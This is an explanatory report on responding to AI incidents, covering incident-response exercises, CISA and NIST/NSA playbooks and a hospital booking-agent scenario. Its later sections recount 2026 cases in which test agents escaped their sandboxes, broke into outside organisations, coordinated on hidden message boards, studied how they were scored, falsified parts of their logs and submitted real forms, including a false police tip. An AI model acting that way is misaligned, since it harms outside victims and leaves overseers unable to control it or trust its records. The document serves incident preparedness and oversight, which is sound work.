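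Then there are the steps that players describe but never carry out. A technician may say, "We would restore the clean file from the backup", and everyone will nod. On the real night he might find that the backup system had faithfully copied the altered file over the clean one. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* distinguishes tabletop exercises from several kinds in which people act, and recommends building up from simple exercises to complex ones over several years. Applied to the hospital, they might look like this:

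| Exercise | What people do | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Talk through their decisions | Staff explain how they would switch off the scan model |
| Drill | Carry out a single step | A night technician restores the clean file on a test server |
| Functional exercise | Respond in real time, while organisers simulate most movements of people and equipment | Staff telephone the vendor and draft the warning as new facts arrive |
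| Full-scale exercise | Respond in real time with real people and equipment, often alongside other organisations | Radiologists come in at night to re-read test scans, and the vendor and Health-ISAC take part |

More realistic exercises cost more and can cause harm, for instance if someone switches off the wrong server. A tabletop exercise is a sensible way to find the obvious gaps before paying for a drill.

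Going beyond discussion is especially worthwhile for control incidents. The hospital's staff may agree that they would "stop the booking agent", but closing its window might leave a scheduled task running or a borrowed password still valid. To find out, a colleague could play the agent on a test copy of the booking system, logging in with the administrator's password and moving appointments. This would show how long the monitoring takes to detect the changes, and whether they stop when somebody presses the stop button.

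## What do AI incident playbooks tell organisations to do?

Most organisations don't seem to have a written procedure for AI incidents that staff could rehearse. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, writes that many have a well-developed plan for cyber incidents, which they have tested on ransomware and stolen passwords, but few have updated it for AI. Hengesbaugh, a lawyer who heads data and cyber work at Baker McKenzie, gives no figures. In-Q-Tel's Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, likewise writes that few organisations are prepared to respond to AI failures.

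### What an ordinary cyber playbook assumes

Suppose the hospital already has a playbook for ransomware, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment. The staff confirm that an intruder has got in, disconnect the infected computers and copy their disks as evidence. They then install a patch to fix the flaw that let the intruder in, restore the files from a backup and reconnect everything. This works because ordinary software has properties that AI systems often lack.

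Ordinary software usually does the same thing when it receives the same input, so an investigator can reproduce a fault. In their October 2026 guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA describe AI agents as "nondeterministic", meaning the same task can turn out differently each time. Suppose the hospital's booking agent uses someone else's password in 1 of every 200 backlogs. An investigator who reruns the task ten times has only a 5 per cent chance of seeing it happen (1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), and would need about 600 reruns for a 95 per cent chance. If ten reruns show nothing, she might well conclude, wrongly, that somebody had misread the logs.

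AI models are also harder to patch than ordinary software. A program's maker can correct the faulty lines, and every customer can install the correction. A model's behaviour comes from a huge set of numbers fixed in training, and usually nobody can identify the few that led the agent to take the password. The developer can retrain the model, the vendor can reword the agent's instructions, and the hospital can remove the agent's access to the folder. Only removing access is both quick and fairly certain to work, but it protects only that folder.

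Three organisations may each hold part of the record of what the booking agent did that night, whereas most of the evidence of a ransomware attack is on the victim's own computers. The hospital has the log of changed appointments. The vendor may have the agent's instructions and a list of the tools it used, and the developer may be the only one who knows which version of the model was running. If they delete their records on different schedules, some could be gone before anyone asks for them.

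A cyber playbook also tends to begin when someone detects an intruder, but many AI incidents don't involve one. Saul (2026), who manages the team that helps Amazon Web Services customers respond to incidents, advises organisations to document in advance how each AI system fails, including where problems can look like "normal" behaviour. Because the booking agent has a valid password, it might never set off an alarm designed to catch intruders.

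Staff may have to act long before they know the cause of an incident, which Brennen says can take weeks to understand. She recommends that every AI system have a "Short-Term Containment Plan" before anyone uses it, setting out what to do with the system until the cause is known. The hospital could switch the scan model off and read scans in order of arrival, which would delay some urgent cases. Or it could leave the model on and have a doctor check every scan labelled "not urgent", but it may not have enough doctors to do this at night. Saul suggests a decision tree showing what staff can isolate without halting essential work and the consequences of doing nothing. The decision tree seems to be the right thing to write first, since night staff can use it without knowing how the model works.

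Playbooks need less rewriting for incidents in which attackers use AI. CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) reported numerous incidents in which intruders used AI agents to automate parts of a break-in. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators. CISA found that these tools let attackers work faster and against more organisations, but do not change their methods or the weaknesses they target. Most of its advice is familiar, such as patching promptly and taking systems off the public internet. A hospital hit by such an attack can follow its ransomware playbook, although it will have less time for each step.

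### Reporting an attack through CISA's playbook

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* is entirely voluntary and covers how to share information about an incident rather than how to stop one. According to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), it is for organisations that provide, develop or adopt AI, so a hospital that uses AI can follow it as well as a developer.

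Suppose the hospital follows the playbook after finding the altered scan model. The security officer can email CISA's JCDC partnership much the same report as she would send to Health-ISAC, including the colour marking, and add what the staff have done so far. CISA's analysts compare the report with what they already know. They can then warn other agencies, partner companies and foreign governments, or use the findings in a public alert, as far as the colour marking allows.

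A report to CISA can reach organisations outside healthcare that use the same underlying image model, and Health-ISAC would miss these. But CISA's analysts may know less than Health-ISAC's about what a hospital can safely switch off, so the security officer has good reason to send the report to both.

CISA said when it released the playbook that it also outlines what the agency does when it receives a report. This was sensible, because a lawyer who knows what will happen to a report is more likely to approve it. CISA invited organisations outside the JCDC to join, and expected the playbook's categories of information to be useful to infrastructure operators more widely.

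CISA asked its partners to build the playbook into their own procedures, improve it as needed and send feedback. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a revised edition. CISA has archived its press release about the playbook under a banner warning that archived material "may not reflect current policy or programs". The playbook itself has no such banner, so this doesn't show that CISA has withdrawn it. The January 2025 text is 21 months older than the agencies' definition of a control incident, and CISA wrote it with attacks on AI systems in mind.

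### Ten practices for agents that overstep

The guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 covers the whole response to a control incident, from preparation to public reporting. Over the preceding summer, several developers' models had got out of their test environments and into real organisations' systems. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the guidance the federal government's most detailed on the cybersecurity of these test environments.

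That origin explains why the agencies wrote mainly for developers and evaluators. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) focuses on agents that work on long tasks with little human supervision, especially models that are not yet on the market or that run with reduced safeguards. It adds that the practices "may also apply" to organisations that use such agents. The hospital is therefore a secondary reader, and some of the advice, such as watching for unauthorised copies of a model's parameters, is for developers.

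Four days later the NSA (2026) went further and encouraged all organisations that use such AI to adopt the practices. Its press release also describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world effects "outside of the user's intent". That description would include prompt injection, which the guidance leaves out, so a hospital relying on the press release would log some ordinary attacks as control incidents.

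The ten practices fall into five stages:

| Stage | Practice | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Limit what the agent can reach, and build a fast way to stop it |
| Prepare | 2. Readiness | Agree how to grade incidents, train staff and hold drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watch for activity nobody expected |
| Detect | 4. Checks on the monitoring | Make sure that the monitors work and are secure |
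| Respond | 5. Evidence | Collect, keep and analyse it |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Limit the damage and stop the unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Containment | Check and strengthen the agent's limits before it resumes |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Coordinate with them |
| Report | 9. Government | Notify it |
| Report | 10. Public | Share information openly |

As part of the first practice, the agencies tell organisations to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". This advice would have changed how the hospital saw the password in its shared folder, because a diligent agent could find and use it while trying to finish a task, even if nobody with bad intentions ever did. The agencies also want a written policy that matches each foreseeable situation to a response, and systems that enforce it automatically. At the hospital, the booking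 system could cut the agent off as soon as it logs in under someone else's name, without waiting for a technician.

For the second practice, organisations should set criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses, run drills, and give outsiders a way to report problems. They should also work with independent auditors. Johnson reports that critics complain Anthropic and OpenAI depend too much on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established incident response firms. A firm experienced in ransomware cases knows how to preserve evidence but may misread an agent's behaviour, while a research group that studies agents may never have run an emergency response.

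The agencies' advice conflicts most with developers' practice on monitoring. According to Johnson, the agencies caution against relying only on other AI systems to watch and restrain the models under test. Yet METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October 2026 that leading developers had come to rely almost entirely on AI for this, because agents produce more data than people can read. A workable compromise is to have an AI system sift the records and people check the cases it flags, plus a random sample of the rest to find out what it misses.

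### Saving the evidence and stopping the agent

During an incident, responders may have to choose between stopping an AI system immediately and preserving evidence. If a technician shuts down the booking agent at once, he may lose its working notes, which are the best clue to why it took the password. If he lets it run while he takes copies, it keeps moving patients' appointments. Brennen lists this choice, which she calls "surveillance vs. interdiction", among nine topics that an organisation's response policy should cover. The others include who makes decisions during an incident, how to reproduce and verify one, and who will revise the procedures.

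The hospital can often avoid the dilemma by cutting off the agent's access first. The technician blocks the agent from the booking system, cancels the borrowed password, copies the agent's records, and only then shuts it down. He can do this only if someone has already built a control that blocks the agent without erasing it, so this step depends on the first practice. If patients are in immediate danger and no such control exists, he should stop the agent and accept the loss of evidence.

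What counts as evidence is wider than in a ransomware case. A useful file on the booking agent would contain:

- the exact instructions it received and the version of the model
- the permissions it had that night
- every folder it opened and every change it made, in order
- any alarms, and what the staff did about them

The file should also record who has held each item and when, known as the chain of custody. Without it, the vendor could later claim that hospital staff had changed the agent's instructions. To keep the evidence, the hospital also has to phone the vendor and the developer that same night and ask them to suspend any automatic deletion. A contract that obliges them to do so would be more reliable than a request.

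Analysis comes last and takes longest. Investigators can rerun the task on a test copy, although they may need hundreds of attempts. They can also ask the agent why it took the password, but its answer is only a lead, since a model can produce a plausible but wrong explanation of its behaviour.

### Letting the agent back on

Organisations recover from ransomware by restoring a clean copy. The hospital has no clean copy of the booking agent to restore, because the version that misbehaved is the one it bought. The seventh practice is therefore to verify and strengthen the limits around the agent before it resumes work.

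That is better than trying to prove that the agent has improved, because ruling out rare behaviour takes many tests. Suppose the vendor rewords the agent's instructions, and the agent then works through 600 test backlogs without borrowing a password. If the old rate of 1 in 200 still applied, the chance of this result would be only about 5 per cent, so the rate has probably fallen. But it might still be 1 in 1,000, and a hospital that works through 50 backlogs a day would then have another incident every 20 days on average. Ruling out that rate with the same confidence would take about 3,000 tests without a borrowed password. The tests would also have to resemble real work closely, because an agent can behave differently in unfamiliar conditions.

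If the hospital instead removes the agent's access to the shared folder and replaces every password stored there, the agent cannot use the old ones. The technician should then check that the block works, for example by trying to open the folder from the agent's account. He also has to look for anything the agent left behind, such as a scheduled task that will move more bookings on Monday. The agencies similarly warn developers that their agents might leave notes for one another in unmonitored parts of a test environment.

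Someone also has to approve restarting the agent. Johnson reports that the agencies want senior executives to be personally involved in pausing and restarting a project, and only after they have heard the risks. An engineer under pressure to meet a deadline has a reason to restart early. An executive does too, but once she has been told about the danger, she will find it harder to claim afterwards that she didn't know. At the hospital, the medical director could sign a short form that states what went wrong, what has changed and what remains unexplained.

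### Telling victims, the government and the public

The last three practices cover reporting to different groups, each of which needs different facts. Affected parties need to know what the agent did to them. If it moved appointments at another clinic, that clinic needs a list of the changes the same day, but the explanation can wait. The agencies use the word "coordinate", which implies that information should go both ways. The clinic may have logs that the hospital needs, and if the clinic restores its calendar while the agent is still running, the agent may change it again.

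The government needs enough detail to see whether similar incidents are happening elsewhere. An AI agent using someone else's password at one hospital is a minor, local problem. But if 30 hospitals report it in a week and all use the same developer's model, the cause is probably in the model, and only someone who receives reports from many operators would notice. This is the best reason to report even minor incidents and near misses. Notification is voluntary, however, so the agencies will see only the cases that operators choose to send, and a model could look safe because its customers don't report incidents.

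Public reporting reaches everyone else, including small hospitals that belong to no sharing centre. But a public account that names the agent and explains exactly where it finds passwords would help a thief who gets into another hospital's network. Security researchers have long handled this problem in ordinary software by warning the people who can fix a flaw before publishing it. The hospital could do the same, telling the vendor and its other customers immediately, and the public after those customers have had time to restrict access to their folders.

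In the guidance, the agencies say that organisations should consult and apply the practices continuously throughout an incident. Readers may still leave reporting until the end, because it is the last of the five stages and the NSA's press release describes organisations that plan for, recognise, triage and contain an incident "and then report" it. Reporting throughout is much better. If finding the cause takes weeks, a clinic that has to wait for the hospital to finish its recovery will keep turning away patients who arrive for appointments that no longer exist.

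### General guides that have not caught up

Most organisations will add AI to the general incident response guide they already follow rather than write a new playbook, so it matters whether those guides cover AI. The standard American guide is NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management*, usually called SP 800-61, whose current, third revision came out in April 2025. It organises incident response around the same functions as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, from governing and protecting systems to detecting, responding and recovering. The October guidance builds on both documents and refers to the framework throughout, so security teams that know SP 800-61 will find the new guidance's structure familiar.

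In July 2025, the White House asked NIST to include AI in incident response standards, and NIST held a workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026, which more than 400 people attended. According to the agenda, one session covered attacks on AI systems, another covered misuse and malfunction, and a panel discussed who is responsible for what when AI agents are involved. NIST announced its report on the workshop, IR 8621, on 2 November in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

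The report's main areas for future work amount to a list of gaps:

- updating NIST's incident response guidelines, including SP 800-61
- new resources to help model developers prepare
- monitoring and the collection of evidence
- sharing information about incidents
- deciding how developers, deployers and users should coordinate and who is responsible for what

Sixteen months after the White House's request, NIST had not yet published its revision of SP 800-61. The list includes evidence even though the October guidance already has a practice on it, which suggests that NIST regards that practice as a start. Responsibility is probably the hardest of the five, because NIST can publish a better evidence checklist on its own authority but cannot settle by guideline whether the hospital, the vendor or the developer must pay for the investigation.

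In the meantime, organisations can use version 1.0 of the AI Incident Response Framework, published in autumn 2025 by the Coalition for Secure AI, a group of technology companies. Hengesbaugh recommends it to organisations adapting their plans. It is mainly for security teams that defend AI systems against attack. The hospital could use it for the altered scan model and use the October guidance for the booking agent.

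CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) gives civilian agencies one standard procedure for incidents and another for software vulnerabilities. The incident procedure is for confirmed malicious activity, so an agency would have trouble knowing whether to use it if its own AI agent overstepped with no attacker involved. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that CISA had modified the playbooks for AI, which the AI Action Plan had recommended. The available copy dates from August 2024, eleven months before the plan.

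Neither of CISA's recent publications fills that gap. The November alert is about how organisations can defend themselves against attackers who use agents, and the October guidance is voluntary advice mainly for developers. The consultation rule that the plan called for matters because people under pressure call the colleagues listed in their playbook, and for now that list may not include anyone who understands models, though a federal security officer can still call the agency's chief AI officer without the rule. CISA wrote that future versions of the federal playbooks might help organisations outside government standardise their response, so the delay may affect hospitals as well as agencies.

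### One control incident, two documents

An invented case shows how CISA's January 2025 playbook and the October 2026 guidance work together. A hospital buys its booking agent from a small vendor, and the agent runs on a large developer's model. One Friday night the agent again uses an administrator's password to clear a backlog. This time the password also gives it access to the calendar of a separate clinic that shares the hospital's MRI scanner. Without being told to, the agent cancels 12 of the clinic's appointments to free the scanner.

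Both documents cover the event, but for different reasons. Under the October guidance it is a control incident because the agent acted without instruction and went beyond the limits of its task, while under CISA's playbook it is a security incident because someone else's calendar was changed without permission. If the agent had kept to the hospital's own calendar and used only access it already had, the hospital could still use the October guidance but would have a weaker case for using the playbook.

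For the first few hours, the security officer needs the October guidance, which covers cutting off the agent, saving the records and keeping the agent out of use until someone has checked its limits. These steps are outside the scope of a playbook about sharing. She also needs to tell the clinic, a step the eighth practice covers.

Both documents direct her to CISA if she tells the government, and both leave that decision to the hospital. Under CISA's playbook, analysts can then warn other organisations through a partnership. The October guidance adds NIST and the NSA as recipients, and NIST is well placed to study whether the developer's model generally tends to borrow passwords. One report could serve all three agencies. Because the 2015 information-sharing law favours reports that go through the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, a cautious lawyer would send the report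 to CISA first and ask whether CISA can pass it on.

Neither document covers some of the hardest decisions of the night, including how to judge the seriousness of the incident. The agencies tell each organisation to develop its own severity scores, and they list common scores as future work. To the developer, 12 cancelled appointments may be among the mildest events of the week, but one of the clinic's affected patients may have waited two months to learn whether a tumour has spread. Until there is a common scale, each company will grade the incident by what it can see, and the developer sees the least of the harm even though it has the most power to change the model.

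Another question is who leads the response. The vendor can change the agent's instructions, the developer can change the model and the hospital can shut the agent down, but none can give the others orders. Without an agreed leader, the vendor could release a fix on Saturday morning that overwrites the version the investigators wanted to examine. The three organisations would do well to settle this in their contracts, since NIST has only begun to work on it.

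The hospital also can't be sure that a warning will reach the vendor's other customers. The vendor knows who they are and could write to all of them in an hour, but it also has the strongest commercial reason to wait. Public reporting, the tenth practice, would let the hospital warn them without the vendor, but the hospital may not dare to name the product if its contract has a confidentiality clause.

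### The clinic's side of the incident

The clinic comes to work on Saturday to find 12 patients missing from its calendar. Everything in the October guidance that concerns the clinic appears there as a task for the organisation that ran the agent. On 3 December 2026 the technology site TechRadar published an opinion piece on this subject by Ariel Parnes. The guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed", according to Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*

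The agencies advise organisations to coordinate with affected parties and to set up a channel, before anything goes wrong, for outsiders to report what the organisation's AI agents are doing. This is useful because the victim may notice a problem first. Their guide is written for operators and concentrates on what operators should do, which is reasonable because only they can stop the agent.

The clinic may not need special guidance in the first hour. It sees a stranger using an administrator's password, and it can follow its ordinary cyber playbook by closing the account, saving the logs and restoring the calendar. Those steps are right whether the stranger is a thief or an AI booking agent. If it is an agent, the clinic has an advantage over a criminal gang's victim, because once it identifies the agent's operator, it can phone them to find out what happened.

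Parnes's criticism is more convincing about what happens afterwards. The clinic has to find out that an agent was involved, and it cannot use an inbound reporting channel if it does not know whose agent it was. It then has to take the hospital's word that the agent has stopped and that the list of 12 appointments is complete. The guidance is voluntary, so the clinic cannot use it to insist on seeing the records. A hospital that fears a lawsuit may send only a brief apology.

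Victims can prepare for some of this. SANS, which trains cybersecurity professionals, has published a self-assessment that covers the possibility that a vendor's internal test breaches a customer's systems. It prompts the customer to decide in advance whom to call, what to request and what it owes its own customers. Another of its questions is whether an organisation could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or could only say that it had found no evidence of tampering. If the clinic kept a daily copy of its calendar somewhere the agent could not reach, it could check the hospital's list for itself.

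SANS also raises a problem that older playbooks would not mention. If a victim uses an AI model to analyse an intruder's files during an incident, the model's provider may refuse to process them, perhaps because they look like material for an attack. SANS asks whether the organisation could switch to a model it controls without going through a purchasing process. A small clinic almost certainly could not, and might need its sharing centre to do the analysis.

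The agencies could close much of the gap with a short companion guide for victims. It would explain how to recognise an agent's activity, how to reach the operator and which records to ask for, starting with those that show every system the agent entered, everything it changed and when it stopped. The operator could still refuse, but the clinic would be able to tell whether an answer was complete.

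## How did information travel in the AI incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people publish AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems. It could tell that AI agents were responsible, but not whose they were. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which did not yet know what they had done.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two of its models when agents running on them escaped their isolated test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to. In a technical report the following month, OpenAI described warning signs that its staff had seen up to six weeks earlier:

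- **Around 26 May:** An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using shared software as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- **5 July:** After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the same software. They took it offline and cancelled the agents' passwords.
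- **6 July:** OpenAI told JFrog, the company that makes the software, about the flaw. The hacking tests resumed the next day.

So some people at OpenAI knew about the message board well before the break-in. But OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about it or why it mattered. This was a failure to share information inside one company, before any question of telling others arose. OpenAI also concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

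Hugging Face was quicker, detecting the break-in within days and announcing it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then it had told law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens. The security company Rescana dates the end of the intrusion to 13 July.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. (Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* dates this contact to 16 July.) On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's responders to strange activity on the company's own systems. The next day they found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and reported that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies now realised they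 were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Hugging Face's complaint to law enforcement had turned out to concern a company it works with, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw it.

The companies made the connection as soon as they compared technical details, which analysts at a sharing centre do routinely. They may have been able to make it on 17 July, but OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the server name. An earlier match would have come too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, but it might have led OpenAI to stop its tests before 19 July, when its agents gained much wider access to the company's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the tests that evening.

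News of the software flaw travelled much faster than news of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw one day after its responders discovered the takeover. By late July, according to Willison (2026) in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, JFrog's release notes credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws, so other users knew to update the software. Companies had decades of practice at reporting flaws to the people who can fix them, but no such custom for telling other developers that agents had started leaving each other messages. Reporting the first flaw also did not stop the agents, which found another way out two days later.

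When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the intruder's records with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which is the problem SANS raises in its self-assessment. The staff switched to a freely available model on their own computers. In its first notice, Hugging Face also advised others to have such a model ready before an incident.

### What METR could examine

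OpenAI let outsiders examine part of the incident. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at the company. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

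About 1,200 agents had used the board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI (2026) had said in its July statement that the models were trying to get the test's solutions, and it gave much the same explanation in its August report. Other developers could miss agents that are studying the scoring if they search their records only for stolen answers.

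METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of their own activity records in about 7 per cent of the cases it reviewed, but it found no sign of large-scale falsification. Anyone whose playbook relies on an agent's records should still keep a second copy that the agent cannot access.

OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the records METR read were from 7 July or later. These dates excluded the message boards of May and the events of 19 July. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were also out of scope. METR's findings are about how information passed between agents. Only OpenAI has publicly explained why the warnings did not pass between people.

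METR also could not run new tests on the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. The analysing agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack.

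OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the arrangement. METR states that, apart from the places METR marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also admits that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators, and that this influenced its decisions about drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and those about what the agents did that week seem credible. But an investigator who needs the company's goodwill to be invited back is in a weaker position than one with a right to enter.

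### Other developers check their records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests for similar events. Anthropic began on 23 July, two days later, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, a Claude model that had been told it was in a simulation broke into a real organisation's systems. The earliest incident was in April.

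Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of them. Neither had noticed anything, and they would probably never have known without Anthropic's search.

Anthropic's first search missed a set of tests that contained a fourth incident, from January. It found these tests in August, while gathering records for METR to examine. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million records, found no other case as serious, and published the results on 9 September.

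Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models wrote that they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models had explained away strong evidence to the contrary and acted recklessly. Anthropic attributes the earlier mistake partly to its wish to publish quickly. This supports the Frontier Model Forum's warning that early explanations of a root cause may be guesses. The victims still needed the July notice, even though its explanation was wrong. A first report should probably describe what happened and leave the cause for a later report.

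METR is to investigate all four incidents under an agreement that looks broader than its arrangement with OpenAI. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported a similar case, in which Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). CNN reported in August that a Meta model had broken into another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had done the same to three companies. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, and it urged developers to log such events systematically.

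### Visa applications and an invented murder tip

In October Anthropic disclosed several more unintended actions by its models, two of which involved no hacking. In one case, agents filed the 20 visa applications whose disclosure led to the White House task force's first action. The first application dates from May and the other 19 from August, and officials had processed none of them when Anthropic found them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The applications were incomplete, and the agents filed them after practice environments had failed to load (Cross, 2026, *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*).

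In the other case, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on random web pages. On 18 July it sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told the model not to create accounts, buy things or submit anything destructive, but had not told it not to submit forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The same disclosure describes other cases in which Claude models exploited software flaws on outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach data offered only for a fee.

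The police learned of Claude's false tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the website's spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators (Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). Fortune also reports that Anthropic briefed the White House and notified every government agency involved in its cases.

The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The actual delay was 81 days. The two months may be the time Anthropic took to find the tip, which would put the discovery in the second half of September.

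The tip and all the visa applications came before 9 September, when Anthropic announced that its search of 481 million records had found nothing else as serious as the four break-ins. The search may not have covered the relevant records, or Anthropic may have judged these events less serious. Either way, what everyone else hears about depends on what a developer chooses to look for. A search for break-ins could easily miss a model that fills in a public form.

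### How long the news took

The table gives the known dates, all in 2026. A blank cell means that no date is known.

| Case | Occurred | Detected | Those affected told | Government told | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 11–13 July | By 16 July (Hugging Face); 20 July (OpenAI) | 20 July | By 16 July (by Hugging Face) | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | From April | 24 July | 27 July | | 30 July |
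| Anthropic's fourth break-in | January | August | By 9 September | | 9 September |
| Visa applications | May (1) and August (19) | | 8 October | 8 October | 9 October |
| False police tip | 18 July | Probably late September | 7 October | 7 October | 9 October |

In the last two cases, the affected party was itself a government body. Neither OpenAI's account of its response nor Anthropic's July post mentions notifying a government agency, though either company could have done so privately.

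These dates give a rough estimate of how long those affected waited. Where only the month is known, the estimate is a range from the shortest possible delay to the longest.

| Case | From the event to the notice | From detection to the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 9 days | Same day |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | 88 to 117 days for the earliest | 3 days |
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | 182 to 251 days | 39 days at most |
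| Visa applications | 130 to 160 days for the first; 38 to 68 for the rest | |
| False police tip | 81 days | Probably one to three weeks |

Where the dates are known, most of the delay came before the developer understood that it had an incident. A sharing centre cannot shorten that part of the delay, since nobody can share an incident they have not found. The same-day figure for Hugging Face understates OpenAI's delay, because it is counted from when OpenAI made the connection rather than from the warnings of May and June.

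These delays may not be typical. A search of old records finds only incidents that everyone missed at the time, and these tend to have long delays. A developer that stops an agent within an hour and quietly phones the victim may never publish anything. There are also few cases, and most are public only because a developer chose to look for them and publish what it found. They cannot show how common such incidents are, or whether a company that has disclosed none has had any.

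### Did sharing centres, exercises or playbooks play any part?

None of the companies' published accounts of these cases mentions a sharing centre. OpenAI and Anthropic may have warned each other privately under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement. But Anthropic credits OpenAI's public announcement with prompting its search, so any earlier private warning from OpenAI was evidently not enough to prompt one.

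A public post therefore had the clearest effect of any channel, and it worked within two days. It also reached developers outside the Forum. But OpenAI published it only after a serious break-in that the victim had already made public. A confidential report in late May, when an agent was only leaving messages, might have prompted Anthropic to check its tests almost two months earlier. Anthropic's records already contained its January and April incidents by then.

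OpenAI's and Anthropic's reactions to their own warning signs show the value of hearing about someone else's incident. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff saw agents misusing shared software and let the test continue. On 23 July, Anthropic's staff saw signs that a model might have reached the internet and stopped all hacking tests the same day. This does not necessarily mean Anthropic's staff were more careful, because they knew how OpenAI's case had ended, which OpenAI's staff could not have known at the time.

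No exercise appears in the published accounts either. One might have helped Hugging Face, where the intruder moved between systems over a weekend. The company later changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that an alert had reached responders late. A tabletop exercise set on a Saturday night could have exposed that problem. An exercise seems less likely to have prepared OpenAI for hundreds of cooperating agents, because a planner would have had to imagine them first.

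OpenAI already had a playbook, its AI safety incident response plan, but the company found that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into the plan's categories of safety and security incidents. It is now adding rules on which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and on who may pause a test. On 27 June, such a rule would have taken the decision away from the on-call staff. The officials in RAND Europe's exercises had the same difficulty when they lacked an agreed threshold for a crisis. In August OpenAI described this work as ongoing, and METR's investigation did not cover it, so outsiders do not know whether the new rules would work in a similar incident.

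## Why might all three fall short without a feedback mechanism?

Suppose all three instruments work perfectly on the night of the altered scan model. The hospital's staff follow their playbook and switch the model off within minutes, as they practised in an exercise. The sharing centre warns the forty other hospitals, which find and remove the file. By morning every hospital is running the vendor's original again. But nobody has asked how a stranger could alter a file between the vendor and a hospital, and six months later the same thing happens to a model that reads mammograms.

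A sharing centre spreads warnings, an exercise reveals weaknesses in a plan, and a playbook lays down a procedure. None of them obliges anyone to find the cause of an incident, remove it or check that it has gone. A feedback mechanism is an arrangement for turning findings from incidents and exercises into changes, and for checking that organisations made the changes and that they worked. The argument for having one goes like this:

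1. An incident is likely to happen again, there or elsewhere, as long as its cause remains.
2. To remove the cause, people have to find it, propose a change, make the change and check that it worked.
3. The three instruments leave most of this work to volunteers.
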